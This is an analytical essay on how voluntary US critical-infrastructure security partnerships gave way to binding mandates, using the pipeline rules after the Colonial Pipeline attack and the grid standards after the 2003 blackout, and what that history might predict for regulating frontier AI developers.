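# When voluntary industry security partnerships gave way to binding mandates, and what that predicts for frontier AI

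## Voluntary partnerships, mandates and the forms between them

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would cripple the country's security, economy or public health. These include power grids, pipelines, waterworks, telephone networks and banks. Private companies own most of these systems in the United States and Britain, and since the late 1990s both governments have mostly asked the owners to protect them rather than ordering them to. Officials call this arrangement a public–private partnership.

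In a voluntary partnership, government advises and shares information, and each firm chooses whether to follow the security guidance. A mandate is a security duty set by law, regulation or order, with a penalty for breach. In several sectors a mandate has replaced the partnership, in some cases soon after an attack. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have also made safety promises, among them the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. A common argument predicts that AI will follow the same path as those sectors, because voluntary security leaves gaps, a visible failure exposes them, and government then makes the rules binding.

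### Why governments chose to ask

Many rich countries privatised their utilities, and by the turn of the millennium some 85 percent of US critical infrastructure was in private hands, according to *Public–private partnerships in national cyber-security strategies* (Carr, 2016). *Critical Infrastructure, Cybersecurity, and Market Failure* (Chung, 2018) gives the same figure. Both take it from earlier documents and neither offers a count, so it is safest to read it as "most". To secure a substation it does not own, a government has to persuade, pay or compel the owner.

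The owners also knew the systems. In 2000 Michael Vatis, an FBI official, told Congress that government had neither the responsibility nor the expertise to act as the private sector's system administrator. In its 2003 cyber strategy, the Bush administration argued that the federal government could not and should not secure the networks of private banks and energy companies.

Successive US presidents called the partnership between government and industry the cornerstone of cyber security, but none defined it. Companies objected that protection good enough for national security would be expensive, and that in a country as litigious as the United States they could not accept legal responsibility for the security of their systems. The government did not want liability for networks it did not run. One witness told a congressional hearing that industry expected the state to deal with organised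 crime, terrorists and hostile governments, while companies dealt with lesser threats. Carr concludes that the partners dispute responsibility more than they share it.

Chung, a law professor, explains in economic terms why this leaves too little security. Protection of infrastructure is a public good because nobody can be excluded from the benefit, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's. A company that hardens its network therefore protects many people who pay it nothing. Suppose a utility faces a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of an attack that would cost it $5 million and its customers $200 million. Removing the risk is worth $50,000 a year to the utility and $2.05 million a year to the utility and its customers together. A well-run utility will stop spending at about $50,000 a year. Carr likewise writes that, in practice, owners accept responsibility for security up to the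 point where preventing an outage costs more than suffering one.

The gap is the difference between what firms are asked to do under a voluntary programme and what they do. Chung's reasoning predicts a gap even where every firm acts sensibly and in good faith, but it does not, on its own, predict a mandate. Economists usually recommend a subsidy when a public good is undersupplied, and Chung proposes one.

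### The American model

President Clinton set the pattern on 22 May 1998 with *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (The White House, 1998). He gave each vulnerable sector a lead agency: the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for water, the Department of Energy for electric power, the Department of Transportation for pipelines, the Treasury for banking. Each agency appointed a liaison official to work with an industry coordinator to assess weaknesses and plan for attacks. Clinton wanted the country to be able to protect its infrastructure within five years.

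Clinton wrote that he preferred owners to take part voluntarily, and he told officials to avoid new regulation where feasible. He allowed regulation "only in the face of a material failure of the market" to protect the public, and even then agencies had to consider incentives and better information first. The founding document of the voluntary model thus already contained a version of the common argument, but its condition was a judgement about markets, which an agency could in principle have made without a recent disaster.

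The directive also called for a centre where companies could pool reports of attacks. According to *Public-Private Partnerships for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a history of the system by the Washington think tank CSIS, the single centre never appeared and sectors built their own. Banks opened the first of these information-sharing and analysis centres in 1999. Four existed by 2001, and eight more followed within two years of the September 11 attacks. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) added two councils for each sector, one of companies and one of government agencies, and created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) as the legal framework for their meetings. DHS exempted CIPAC from a 1972 law that opens the meetings and papers of federal advisory bodies to the public, so that a company could describe a weakness without publishing it.

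CSIS researchers interviewed 38 people about how voluntary partnerships fare. Partnerships with a defined task and a deadline, such as fixing the Y2K date bug in old software, did better than open-ended ones. Infrastructure security is a highly open-ended task.

President Obama rebuilt the system in February 2013, fixing the number of sectors at 16 and ordering work on a common baseline for cyber security. A year later the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards laboratory, published that baseline as the Cybersecurity Framework. It sorted the work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond, recover) and let each company decide how far to go in each. Congress later wrote the lead agencies' role into statute and renamed them sector risk management agencies.

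Brooks, Fixler and Montgomery (2023) point out in *Revising Public-Private Collaboration to Protect U.S. Critical Infrastructure* that some lead agencies can regulate their sector and others cannot. They judged that "voluntary security relationships are not delivering the necessary results", and noted that no agency had updated its 2015 sector plan, although the rules called for a new one every four years. They still wanted to keep the model, with a mix of regulation, incentives and collaboration.

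### The machinery in 2025 and 2026

Much of this apparatus has since stopped operating, and the government has rebuilt part of it. In March 2025 DHS abolished CIPAC and the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board through its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), which carried out an executive order on shrinking the bureaucracy. In a letter posted by GPA Midstream (2025), electricity, oil and gas associations asked the government to preserve the exemption from open-meeting rules by some other means, but it did not do so for more than a year. The oil and gas sector stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from a national security think tank.

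On 1 July 2026 DHS launched a successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It runs for two years at a time. Industries used to choose their own representatives, but the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps companies defend their networks, now makes the final decision on members.

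Accounts differ on whether companies got their legal protection back. FDD's analysts write that the new body keeps it, while Smart Cities Dive found that the body lacks the liability protections companies had relied on under CIPAC. The two probably mean different protections. The DHS notice, quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, exempts the new councils from the open-meeting law, but industry's complaint is about legal exposure for what companies disclose there.

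A separate law from 2015 shields companies that share threat data, and its protections are also in doubt. A stopgap extends them only until 11 December 2026, and banks and utilities want them extended to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Renewal has stalled because Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists on adding a provision about speech, which has little to do with infrastructure (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

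CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce and cut back its help to operators, McKay (2026) reported in November in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* Some companies have begun organising without the government's lead. In May 2026, a new Alliance for Critical Infrastructure set out to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis, according to Geller (2026) in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*.

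A voluntary programme needs staff, legal immunities and trust, and a government can withdraw all of these without putting a rule in their place. Supporters of the common argument tend to overlook this and assume that a voluntary programme lasts until a mandate replaces it. When CIPAC ended, some companies shared less information, and sixteen months later another council replaced it.

### Degrees of bindingness

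Several forms fall between a voluntary request and a rule enforced by fines. They can be compared by who writes their content and what a firm loses by ignoring it.

| Form | Who writes the content | What a firm risks by ignoring it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Government, usually with industry | Nothing in law | The NIST Cybersecurity Framework |
| Public pledge | The firm, alone or with government | Its reputation | The Accord |
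| Condition of a contract or benefit | Government | The contract or benefit | Pentagon contractors must meet NIST security requirements |
| Industry rule with a backstop | An industry body | Action by the regulator | Electricity reliability standards, which an industry body drafts and a federal commission approves |
| Law requiring firms to keep their own plans | The firm | A penalty for having no plan | A 2018 law under which all but the smallest community water systems must assess their risks and plan for emergencies |
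| Detailed rule with fines | Government | A fine | The security directives that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued to pipeline operators in 2021 |

A backstop is a regulator's credible power to step in if an industry does not keep its own rules. A security directive is an emergency order that TSA can issue without the usual public rulemaking. The last two rows of the table are mandates. An industry rule is also a mandate once a regulator has approved it and can punish a breach, as in electricity. A contract condition is not quite a mandate, because a firm can escape it by giving up the work, though a company that sells mainly to the Pentagon has little practical freedom to do that.

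The steps are less distinct than the table suggests, because companies do much of their voluntary work with the threat of regulation in mind. Carr notes that government hands tasks to industry on the understanding that it can hold off regulating if industry performs them. She reports that a 2010 study by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found four of five sectors largely meeting official expectations that they would carry out plans and best practices, with information technology the exception.

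The same text can also move from one form to another. NIST's Framework is optional for a private utility, but in 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it. A pledge can also become enforceable, since the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. Lawmakers may also turn what firms already promise or do into a legal duty, which is called codification. Laws that require AI developers to publish and follow their safety frameworks are an example. A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on how it tests for and limits severe risks from its models.

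A law that requires a plan but leaves its content to the firm may change behaviour less than a strict contract would. A detailed rule that nobody inspects may also change it less than a pledge that competitors and journalists watch closely. A firm could face consequences for breaking a binding rule, but how much security it buys may also depend on what the rule requires and whether anyone checks compliance.

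### The argument in five premises

Written out, the common argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Gaps exist. Under a voluntary partnership, firms do materially less than the programme asks. The pipeline history tests this most directly.
2. A visible failure creates demand for rules. Such a failure or attack, when it moves government from asking to requiring, is a trigger event. Pipelines bear on this too. Europe and Britain test it from the other side, because governments there adopted mandates without waiting for a disaster.
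3. Someone has the legal authority to act. The easiest case is standing authority, meaning power to impose a mandate that an agency already holds when the event happens. Electricity and nuclear power show what it looks like when the state stands behind an industry's rules, and drinking water shows an agency acting on disputed power.
4. The rule lasts. It has to survive courts, legislatures and changes of government. Chemicals and telecoms are the hard cases, since binding rules in both came to an end.
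5. Frontier AI is like infrastructure in the respects that made the first four premises true. Here the evidence is the AI companies' record of keeping their promises, the first binding AI rules and the incidents of 2026.

Conclusion: voluntary frontier AI commitments will give way to lasting mandates.

The argument needs all five premises to hold, though part of its appeal is that each sounds likely enough. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be about 33 percent (0.8⁵). Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the number is only an illustration, but it shows why a single striking case in which every premise happened to hold is weak support for a forecast.

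That 33 percent is the chance that AI follows this particular route, but mandates could arrive by another. A legislature might codify existing practice without a trigger event, or companies might ask for a uniform rule to avoid having to follow different state laws. The conclusion could therefore be true even if premise 2 is false. It depends more on premises 3 and 4, because a lasting mandate needs legal authority and, by definition, has to last.

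## Pipelines: from guidelines to security directives

American pipelines fit the common argument more closely than any other sector. TSA relied on voluntary guidelines for most of two decades. Then criminals hacked the country's largest fuel pipeline in May 2021, and three weeks later the agency imposed the industry's first binding cybersecurity rules. But TSA had held the authority to impose them for years and had already written much of their text.

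### Two decades of guidelines

Congress created TSA after the attacks of 11 September 2001, mainly to protect aviation. It also made the agency responsible for pipeline security, because pipelines count as a form of transport, and gave it the power to issue whatever regulations it needed. In 2007 Congress told DHS, TSA's parent department, to send pipeline operators security recommendations and to turn them into regulations, with inspections and enforcement, if the department judged that appropriate.

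TSA chose to issue guidelines in 2011 and revised them in March 2018. They covered both physical and computer security, and TSA stated in the introduction that they imposed no requirements on anyone (National Security Archive, 2021). The pipeline industry argued that it needed no regulation because operators had voluntarily adopted effective programmes, according to *Pipeline Security*, a Congressional Research Service briefing from before the attack.

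Jack Fox, who ran TSA's pipeline programme from 2002 to 2016, defended this approach in Stars and Stripes' *Colonial hack exposed government's light-touch oversight of pipeline cybersecurity* (2021). He said he could get companies to change something the next day with one phone call. That speed is a serious argument for a voluntary partnership, since a formal rule can take years. But it works only if the caller knows what to ask for and can tell whether companies have done it. Fox's unit could do neither with confidence on cyber security. He tried to hire a couple of specialists in 2008 and never got them, and he estimated that aviation took 90 percent of TSA's resources. His staff believed that companies were doing the right thing, he said, but "we just didn't have the expertise" to be sure.

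At a congressional hearing in 2010, eleven years before TSA issued security directives for pipelines, Representative Christopher Carney asked Fox whether pipelines needed regulation. Fox replied that TSA was still working on its partnership with industry, and a security director from the utility NiSource testified that regulations waste resources. Carney worried that "there is no problem until there is a problem, until something happens", and that people would then ask why nobody had regulated pipelines.

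### What auditors found in 2018

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the programme in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018). TSA checked on operators through voluntary visits, either to review a company's security policies or to inspect individual sites. Its pipeline branch had 14 staff in 2012 and 2013, only Fox in 2014, and six staff from 2015 to 2018. TSA had reorganised so that generalists covered several kinds of transport, but it abandoned the change after companies complained that they were spending visits teaching inspectors about pipelines.

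The branch did no policy reviews in fiscal year 2014 and 23 in the first ten months of fiscal 2018. For five years it didn't record whether companies had acted on its recommendations. It was still choosing which companies to visit from a risk ranking last calculated in 2014 with 2010 data on fuel volumes, and the ranking method didn't specifically account for cyber threats.

GAO found that TSA inspected mainly the sites that operators had declared critical. The operators of at least 34 of the 100 highest-risk pipeline systems had declared none, and data were missing for another ten. TSA's criteria were vague. One was that losing the site could "cause mass casualties or significant health effects", which one operator said could mean a particular number of people or enough patients to overwhelm the local health department. Three of the ten operators GAO interviewed said that some companies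 might be taking advantage of the vagueness. TSA officials answered that the companies declaring no critical sites had enough spare capacity that no single site was essential, and that staff had questioned them closely. Some of these operators may well have been right, but GAO concluded that TSA could not be sure it had found all the critical sites.

Operators followed the guidelines more closely than critics implied. All ten operators told GAO they had implemented the guidelines they considered applicable, although one had skipped the vulnerability assessments recommended every three years because it lacked staff. TSA officials said no operator had ever refused a policy review or a site inspection. After the Colonial attack, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee cited TSA's estimate that 80 percent of the operators it reviewed in fiscal 2018 complied. Richard Glick, a federal energy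 regulator, had already told Congress in 2019 that "80% doesn't cut it", according to The Record's *Pipeline cyberattack comes after years of government warnings* (2021). Critics like him could point to electricity, where standards were already mandatory.

The 80 percent figure is probably too generous. John Cusimano, an industrial security consultant, told Stars and Stripes that TSA's assessors accepted general answers without following up and that the cyber reviews were "pretty easy" to get through. TSA based the guidelines' cyber section on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework but omitted parts of it, including a step for analysing an incident afterwards and learning from it. So the first premise holds for pipelines, with a qualification. Firms fell somewhat short of the guidelines, but the larger weakness was that TSA asked for too little and could not check compliance.

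DHS accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations, though it called the phrase "significant weaknesses" a mischaracterisation, according to E&E News' *TSA's oversight isn't ensuring pipeline security, GAO reports*. TSA began to improve the programme as GAO had asked, but the programme remained voluntary. In December 2018 TSA introduced a much more thorough visit, the validated architecture design review, in which specialists examine how a company has built its networks and analyse traffic on the important parts. From October 2019 it expanded the pipeline staff from six positions to 34, and in April 2021 it updated the criteria for critical sites. S&P Global (2021) reported that TSA had closed seven of the ten recommendations by the week of the attack.

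### The attack on Colonial Pipeline

Colonial's 5,500 miles of pipe run from the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor and carry nearly half the fuel the East Coast uses. In 2020, TSA asked the company to take part in one of the new architecture reviews. Colonial put it off, citing the Covid lockdown and a move to a new headquarters. TSA tried again at the end of March 2021, and the two sides tentatively discussed holding the review in mid-May.

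Reports differ on how often Colonial postponed TSA's reviews. At the House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing *Cyber Threats in the Pipeline* (2021), Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman said that TSA had asked at least 13 times and that Colonial had sometimes not answered its emails. Her count included requests for physical inspections. Stars and Stripes counted three discussions, all about the architecture review and the last apparently after the attack. Sonya Proctor, the TSA official who testified, gave a milder account, describing a conversation that had gone on for some time with a company TSA had reviewed before. In all three accounts, Colonial postponed the cyber review, which it was free to do.

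Whether the delay mattered is much less clear. The hackers got in on 29 April, so a mid-May review would have come too late. A review in 2020 might have caught the weakness they used, but nobody can show that it would have.

The hackers used an old account on Colonial's virtual private network, which lets staff log in remotely. The account, which Colonial did not intend to be in use, required only a password, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colonial CEO Defends Hack Response and Offers Lessons Learned*. A month after the attack, investigators still did not know how the hackers had obtained the login details. However, Colonial said it had hired four independent firms to assess its cyber risks over four years and had raised its spending on information technology by about half since 2017.

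Just before 5 a.m. on Friday 7 May 2021, a Colonial Pipeline employee found a ransom note on a company computer. In *Testimony of Joseph Blount*, Blount (2021), the company's chief executive, described what followed. A control-room supervisor ordered the whole system to stop, workers began the shutdown at about 5:55, and by 6:10 they had confirmed that every line was down. A criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted the business computers. Colonial itself halted the pipeline as a precaution, to keep the malware away from the separate systems that run pumps and valves. As of 12 May, investigators had found no sign that the attackers had reached those systems.

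Blount approved a ransom payment of $4.4 million that same day. Colonial had called the FBI about the attack but told it about the payment only afterwards, according to two congressional aides. On 7 June the Justice Department announced that it had recovered most of the money (Tucker and Fox, 2021, *Colonial Pipeline CEO will testify before the Senate on ransomware hack*). Colonial began restarting the pipeline on the evening of 12 May and said the next day that it was again delivering to all its markets, about six days after the shutdown. By then drivers in the Southeast had been panic buying, and filling stations had run short of fuel.

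The government never formally classified the attack as a "significant cyber incident" under its own response policy. Eric Goldstein of CISA told the House hearing that a trusted contractor had the hack itself under control and that the ransomware was a well-known type. The fuel shortage made the event politically important, and a more sophisticated intrusion that left the pumps running might not have changed policy.

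### The May and July directives

TSA already had the legal power to issue security directives. It can issue one if its administrator determines that transport security needs immediate protection, without the homeland security secretary's prior approval and regardless of executive orders that require cost-benefit analysis. The main check is the Transportation Security Oversight Board, a panel of senior officials that must ratify a directive within 90 days for it to stay in force.

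TSA used this power in TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01* (2021), which took effect on 28 May, 21 days after Colonial found the ransom note. It applied only to operators whom TSA had told that their systems were critical, and it gave them three duties:

- They had to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours of identifying them.
- They had to name a cyber security coordinator, whom officials could reach at any hour.
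- They had to compare their practices with the cyber section of the 2018 guidelines, list the gaps, set a timetable for closing them, and report all this to TSA and CISA within 30 days.

The third duty made the existing guidelines almost a rule. In *Regulatory Alchemy*, Dempsey (2021), a cyber security lawyer, pointed out that it did not expressly require companies to carry out the fixes they had listed. He still called it a big change, because regulators outside a few sectors had rarely demanded such reports. He also doubted that binding guidelines would make pipelines much safer, since they might concern process more than actual protection.

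TSA issued a second, stricter directive on 19 July, 73 days after the attack. Some accounts say 74 because DHS announced it the next day. The directive required operators to adopt specific protections against ransomware, prepare a contingency and recovery plan, and undergo a review of their network design, which GAO (2021) described as annual. Colonial had postponed a similar review when it was voluntary. GAO considered the directive important because the guidelines left out key protective measures. TSA withheld the text from the public because it described the defences that companies would use.

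Before the attack, TSA already had most of what it needed for the May directive. It had the emergency power, a cybersecurity section in its guidelines to measure companies against, and a list of the most critical systems, which the 2007 law required it to identify. The July directive required new drafting, and TSA soon had to rewrite it.

### Five years of emergency rules

Operators who could not carry out a measure could propose an alternative for TSA's approval. They sent in more than 380 such requests, or nearly four for each of the roughly 100 operators that TSA has said fall under the directives. In July 2022 the agency rewrote the July 2021 directive, replacing most of the prescribed steps with outcomes that each company could decide how to reach. The required outcomes include keeping office networks separate from pipeline controls, limiting who can log in, and monitoring continuously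 for intruders. Each operator writes its own implementation plan, according to *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a guide by the industrial security company Dragos. The mandate thus moved partway from a detailed rule towards a law that requires firms to keep their own plans, though TSA still sets the outcomes. In 2023 TSA added a duty to test those plans, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Updates Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2023).

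Enforcement of the 2021 directives lagged. The department's inspector general (DHS OIG 2023) judged that the directives should strengthen operators if companies implemented them, but found that TSA had not ensured that all companies met the requirements on time. HSToday reported from the same audit that TSA had no formal system for tracking what operators did. GAO had found much the same failure in 2018, when the programme was voluntary. Reporting to TSA had since become mandatory, but the agency still struggled to follow up on what companies reported.

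GAO (2024) found in November that TSA and DHS had fully carried out only one of its six cyber security recommendations for surface transport and had partly addressed another. Earlier that year, GAO had also criticised the directives for not matching leading practice on ransomware, according to ITPro's *TSA failed to meet pipeline cybersecurity recommendations, says US government watchdog* (2024).

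TSA has kept the directives in force by renewing them about once a year. It started work on a permanent rule in 2022, and the inspector general urged it to finish. TSA published a proposed rule, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024), on 7 November 2024. It would require higher-risk operators to evaluate their cyber security every year, write an implementation plan and schedule regular assessments of that plan. The rule would cover about 293 operators, including 115 pipeline systems, and cost an estimated $2.14 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). As of June 2026, TSA had not finished the rule. *Cybersecurity* suggested that President Trump's orders to cut regulatory burdens could delay it further and narrow its scope.

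| Date | Step | Days after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2021 | May directive takes effect | 21 |
| 3 July 2021 | Oversight board ratifies it | 57 |
| 19 July 2021 | TSA issues the July directive | 73 |
| 7 November 2024 | TSA publishes a proposed permanent rule | 1,280 |
| 26 June 2026 | Rule still unfinished | 1,876 |

A mandate that depends on annual renewal is easier to drop than a finished regulation because officials only have to let it lapse, which they have not done so far. The Trump administration renewed the July directive in May 2025, despite its general policy of deregulation. In a January 2026 filing, TSA asked for approval to keep collecting the paperwork behind the directive. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the request covers another three years and an estimated 80,231 hours of operators' work annually, or about 800 hours per company. The request suggests that TSA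 expected the emergency rules to continue for some time.

A court ruling has also strengthened TSA's position. In 2021 Dempsey noted that the law TSA relied on did not grant regulatory power as explicitly as it could have. In 2023 TSA imposed cyber security requirements on airports, also on an emergency basis, and the operator of Spokane's airport challenged them. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge on 20 January 2026. Judge Neomi Rao wrote that Congress had given TSA substantial authority, and the court held that this authority covers cyber security, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSA Defeats Spokane Airport Board's Cybersecurity Rule Challenge* (2026). The ruling concerned airports, so a pipeline company could still raise other arguments, but it would struggle to claim that TSA has no power over cyber security.

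### How much the attack explains

There is a strong case that the attack caused TSA to issue its directive on 28 May 2021. TSA had been able to regulate pipelines for nearly twenty years and had declined to. As late as April 2021, it was still refining guidelines that companies could ignore and trying to arrange a voluntary visit to Colonial. Proctor told the House hearing that TSA had issued the May directive in response to the intrusion.

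Earlier warnings had not moved TSA to regulate. Hackers broke into the networks of American gas pipeline companies in a campaign that began in December 2011 and that Stars and Stripes described as Chinese. Activists forced five crude oil pipelines to shut down in October 2016. In 2019 US intelligence agencies warned publicly that foreign states could disrupt a gas pipeline for days or weeks. None of these events emptied filling stations across several states, and TSA responded over those years with better guidelines and more reviews.

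Joe Biden had also become president in January 2021, and his officials were already pressing for stronger cyber security after a series of foreign intrusions. An official told reporters that the May directive reflected that wider effort as well as the pipeline attack, according to Fortune (2021). TSA later imposed cyber security duties on railways and airports, though neither had suffered a shutdown on Colonial's scale. An administration less inclined to regulate might have responded to the same attack by pushing every operator to accept a voluntary review.

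By 2021, TSA also had more staff and had begun training some of its inspectors in cyber security. In 2014, when Fox was working alone, the agency could have issued an order but would have had almost nobody to read the replies.

TSA's legal authority helps explain why pipeline operators faced a mandate so soon after the attack. Representative Yvette Clarke, who co-chaired the June hearing, wanted owners in every critical sector to report cyber incidents to CISA, which is close to what TSA had just required of pipelines. CISA had no power to demand such reports, so Congress had to pass a law, which it did in 2022. The law gave CISA until October 2025 to write the detailed rule, but CISA had not finished as of June 2026. Pipeline operators came under a reporting duty 21 days after the attack, while most of the other companies Clarke had in mind were still waiting for theirs five years later.

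Scale explains some of the difference, since CISA's rule would cover about 316,000 organisations and TSA's directives cover about 100. But TSA's own permanent rule would apply to fewer than 300 operators and is also unfinished. This suggests that much of the delay comes from the ordinary process of public notice, comment and cost estimates, which TSA used its emergency power to skip in May 2021.

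## Electricity and nuclear power: industry rules backed by the state

TSA wrote the pipeline rules itself. In electricity and nuclear power, companies write many of the rules and do much of the inspecting, and a federal regulator can step in if they do either job badly. American grid standards start as industry drafts, but a utility can face a heavy fine for breaking one. Nuclear operators inspect one another's plants through a private institute that no law requires them to join.

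### Voluntary grid standards, 1968 to 2003

On 9 November 1965 a power failure cut off about 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. Congress considered a reliability bill in 1967 but did not pass it, according to *Milestones*, a chronology by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Utilities formed NERC, then under another name, in 1968 to write common operating standards. It had no power to punish anyone and relied on reciprocity, peer pressure and its members' shared interest in a working grid. The voluntary rules that followed the blackout lasted nearly forty years.

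Utilities had good reason to press one another on reliability. The power lines of the eastern United States and much of eastern Canada form a single connected system, so one careless company can black out its neighbours. For decades, about 200 utilities each generated, transmitted and sold power in their own territory. Congress opened the wholesale market to competition in 1992, and Abel, Parker and Stitt (2005) reported to Congress in *Electric Utility Restructuring* that many industry experts had come to think this made reliability harder to maintain. A company competing on price has less reason to pay for precautions that mostly protect others, the problem Chung described for infrastructure in general.

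NERC itself decided that voluntary compliance would not survive competition. In Senate testimony, it joined a coalition of state, consumer and industry groups in backing legislation to make its guidelines mandatory. The Senate passed a bill on 30 June 2000 (Congressional Record, *Electric Reliability 2000 Act*, 2000), but the House did not. The following year, the *National Energy Security Act of 2001* (U.S. Senate, 2001) proposed a new section 215 of the Federal Power Act to set up an "electric reliability organization" under government oversight. That bill also stalled. Meanwhile, NERC replaced its 47-member board, which included transmission owners, with ten independent members and declared itself a standard setter, which alarmed some companies (Thomas, *NERC's plan to set electric grid standards raises questions*, 2001).

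### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Under a principle called N-1, grid operators must run the system so that it would survive the sudden loss of any single component, however important. After a loss, they have 30 minutes to make the system able to survive another. At 3:05 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the grid around Cleveland and Akron still met this standard and could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

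Over the next 40 minutes, three main power lines belonging to the Ohio utility FirstEnergy failed one after another because they had touched trees that the company had not cut back. FirstEnergy's control room did not understand what was happening. Its alarm software had stopped working at 2:14, and nobody there realised it until 3:42. The regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), was also supposed to monitor the grid, but one of its engineers had switched off the automatic timer on a program that models the grid, corrected an error, and gone to lunch without switching the timer back on.

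The failures spread out of Ohio shortly after 4 p.m. About 50 million people in eight states and Ontario lost power, and some American customers went without it for four days. The blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion.

NERC identified seven breaches of its own standards. FirstEnergy committed four, including failing to return the system to a safe state and failing to warn its neighbours. The other three concerned MISO and the neighbouring coordinator, PJM. The standards were also weak. NERC had no specific requirements for trimming trees, although overgrown trees had brought down all three lines. Its audits of grid operators were irregular, and a company that failed one did not have to fix the problem.

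The task force blamed this on NERC's dependence on its members, who funded it through dues and voted on its standards. A vague standard reflected what utilities had been willing to accept. Several causes of the blackout closely resembled those of earlier blackouts, which investigators had already told the industry to correct. The first premise of the common argument is better supported for electricity than for pipelines, because investigators could tie particular breaches to the blackout. Even so, the task force wrote only that clear and mandatory standards "might have averted" the start of the blackout.

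The blackout was an accident that began with tall trees and faulty software. An Egyptian media outlet published a claim of responsibility in al-Qaeda's name, but investigators found no sign of sabotage or hacking, and an FBI official told Congress that the claim was wishful thinking. The task force still devoted 13 of its 46 recommendations to physical and cyber security. Congress then included cybersecurity in the new law, which led to binding cybersecurity rules for the electricity industry.

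### How long the law took

The task force's most important recommendation was that Congress pass the reliability provisions already before it. The chair of a U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 108-444*) called the blackout the "most recent reminder that voluntary reliability rules did not work". Few prominent people disagreed, but the provisions were part of a large energy bill, and Congress spent two years arguing about other parts of it, including legal protection for makers of a petrol additive.

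President Bush signed the Energy Policy Act on 8 August 2005, 725 days after the blackout. It added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity sales, chose NERC as the official standards body in 2006. The first standards became enforceable in June 2007, and FERC approved eight cyber security standards in January 2008.

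TSA already had the authority to act and did so within weeks of the Colonial attack. The electricity industry waited almost four years for a mandate after a much larger failure, even though its own standards body wanted one. The task force had urged FERC to use its existing powers fully in the meantime, while conceding that many companies lay outside them. The blackout probably helped the law pass, since similar bills had failed in quieter years, but it was not the source of the law's idea or text.

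### From a draft to a fine

A grid standard now goes through seven steps.

1. **Request.** Someone proposes a new or revised standard. FERC can also order NERC to produce one on a given subject.
2. **Drafting.** A team made up largely of industry specialists writes the text. NERC publishes the draft, the comments on it and the reasons for it.
3. **Ballot.** Companies and other registered voters decide whether to accept it, and it needs a two-thirds majority. In July 2026, for example, voters approved a revised standard on how solar, wind and battery plants should behave during grid disturbances by 88.12 percent, over the opposition of the New York State Reliability Council, as NYSRC's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026) records.
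4. **Adoption.** NERC's independent board votes on the standard.
5. **Federal review.** FERC approves the standard, which makes it binding, or sends it back. It cannot rewrite the text.
6. **Inspection.** Six regional organisations audit companies on NERC's behalf. They also make spot checks and require companies to certify their own compliance, and many breaches come to light because a company reports itself.
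7. **Penalty.** The regional organisation proposes a penalty, which the company can accept, negotiate or contest. NERC files the result with FERC, and it takes effect after 30 days unless FERC decides to review it. FERC can also investigate and fine a company on its own initiative.

The third step gives the industry considerable influence over the others. In the *2009 FERC Cybersecurity Letter* to Representative Edward Markey, FERC chairman Wellinghoff (2009) pointed out that drafters know a standard fails if a third of the voters reject it, so the ballot can weaken a text before anyone votes. He also complained that standards typically took years and that an open process was a poor way to deal with a secret threat. FERC had no power to order emergency measures. Congress created such a power in 2015 but gave it to the energy secretary, who can use it once the president declares a grid security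 emergency.

Setting standards quickly remains a problem. Mitchell, who works for one of the regional organisations, wrote in *NERC Standard Modernization Effort Moves to Implementation Phase* that the existing process can struggle to keep pace with new risks. Mitchell (2026), *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*, reports that NERC's board accepted a plan in February 2026 to change how the organisation starts, writes and ballots standards.

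Congress allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, a limit that has since risen with inflation. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout. The largest penalty for breaking the security standards came in 2019, when a utility that reporters identified as Duke Energy accepted a $10 million fine for 127 violations. That was about 0.04 percent of Duke's annual revenue. NERC had withheld the company's name, and since 2020 NERC and FERC have treated their filings on such penalties as confidential, so a utility with poor cybersecurity risks less embarrassment than one that causes a blackout.

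### Letting utilities decide what was critical

The first cyber security standards applied only to equipment connected with a utility's "critical assets", and each utility drew up its own list. NERC surveyed the results for the second half of 2008. In a letter to the industry, *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*, its chief security officer reported that only 31 percent of the separate companies that replied had identified any critical asset (Assante, 2009). The figure was 29 percent among companies that owned or ran power stations and just under 63 percent among owners of transmission lines.

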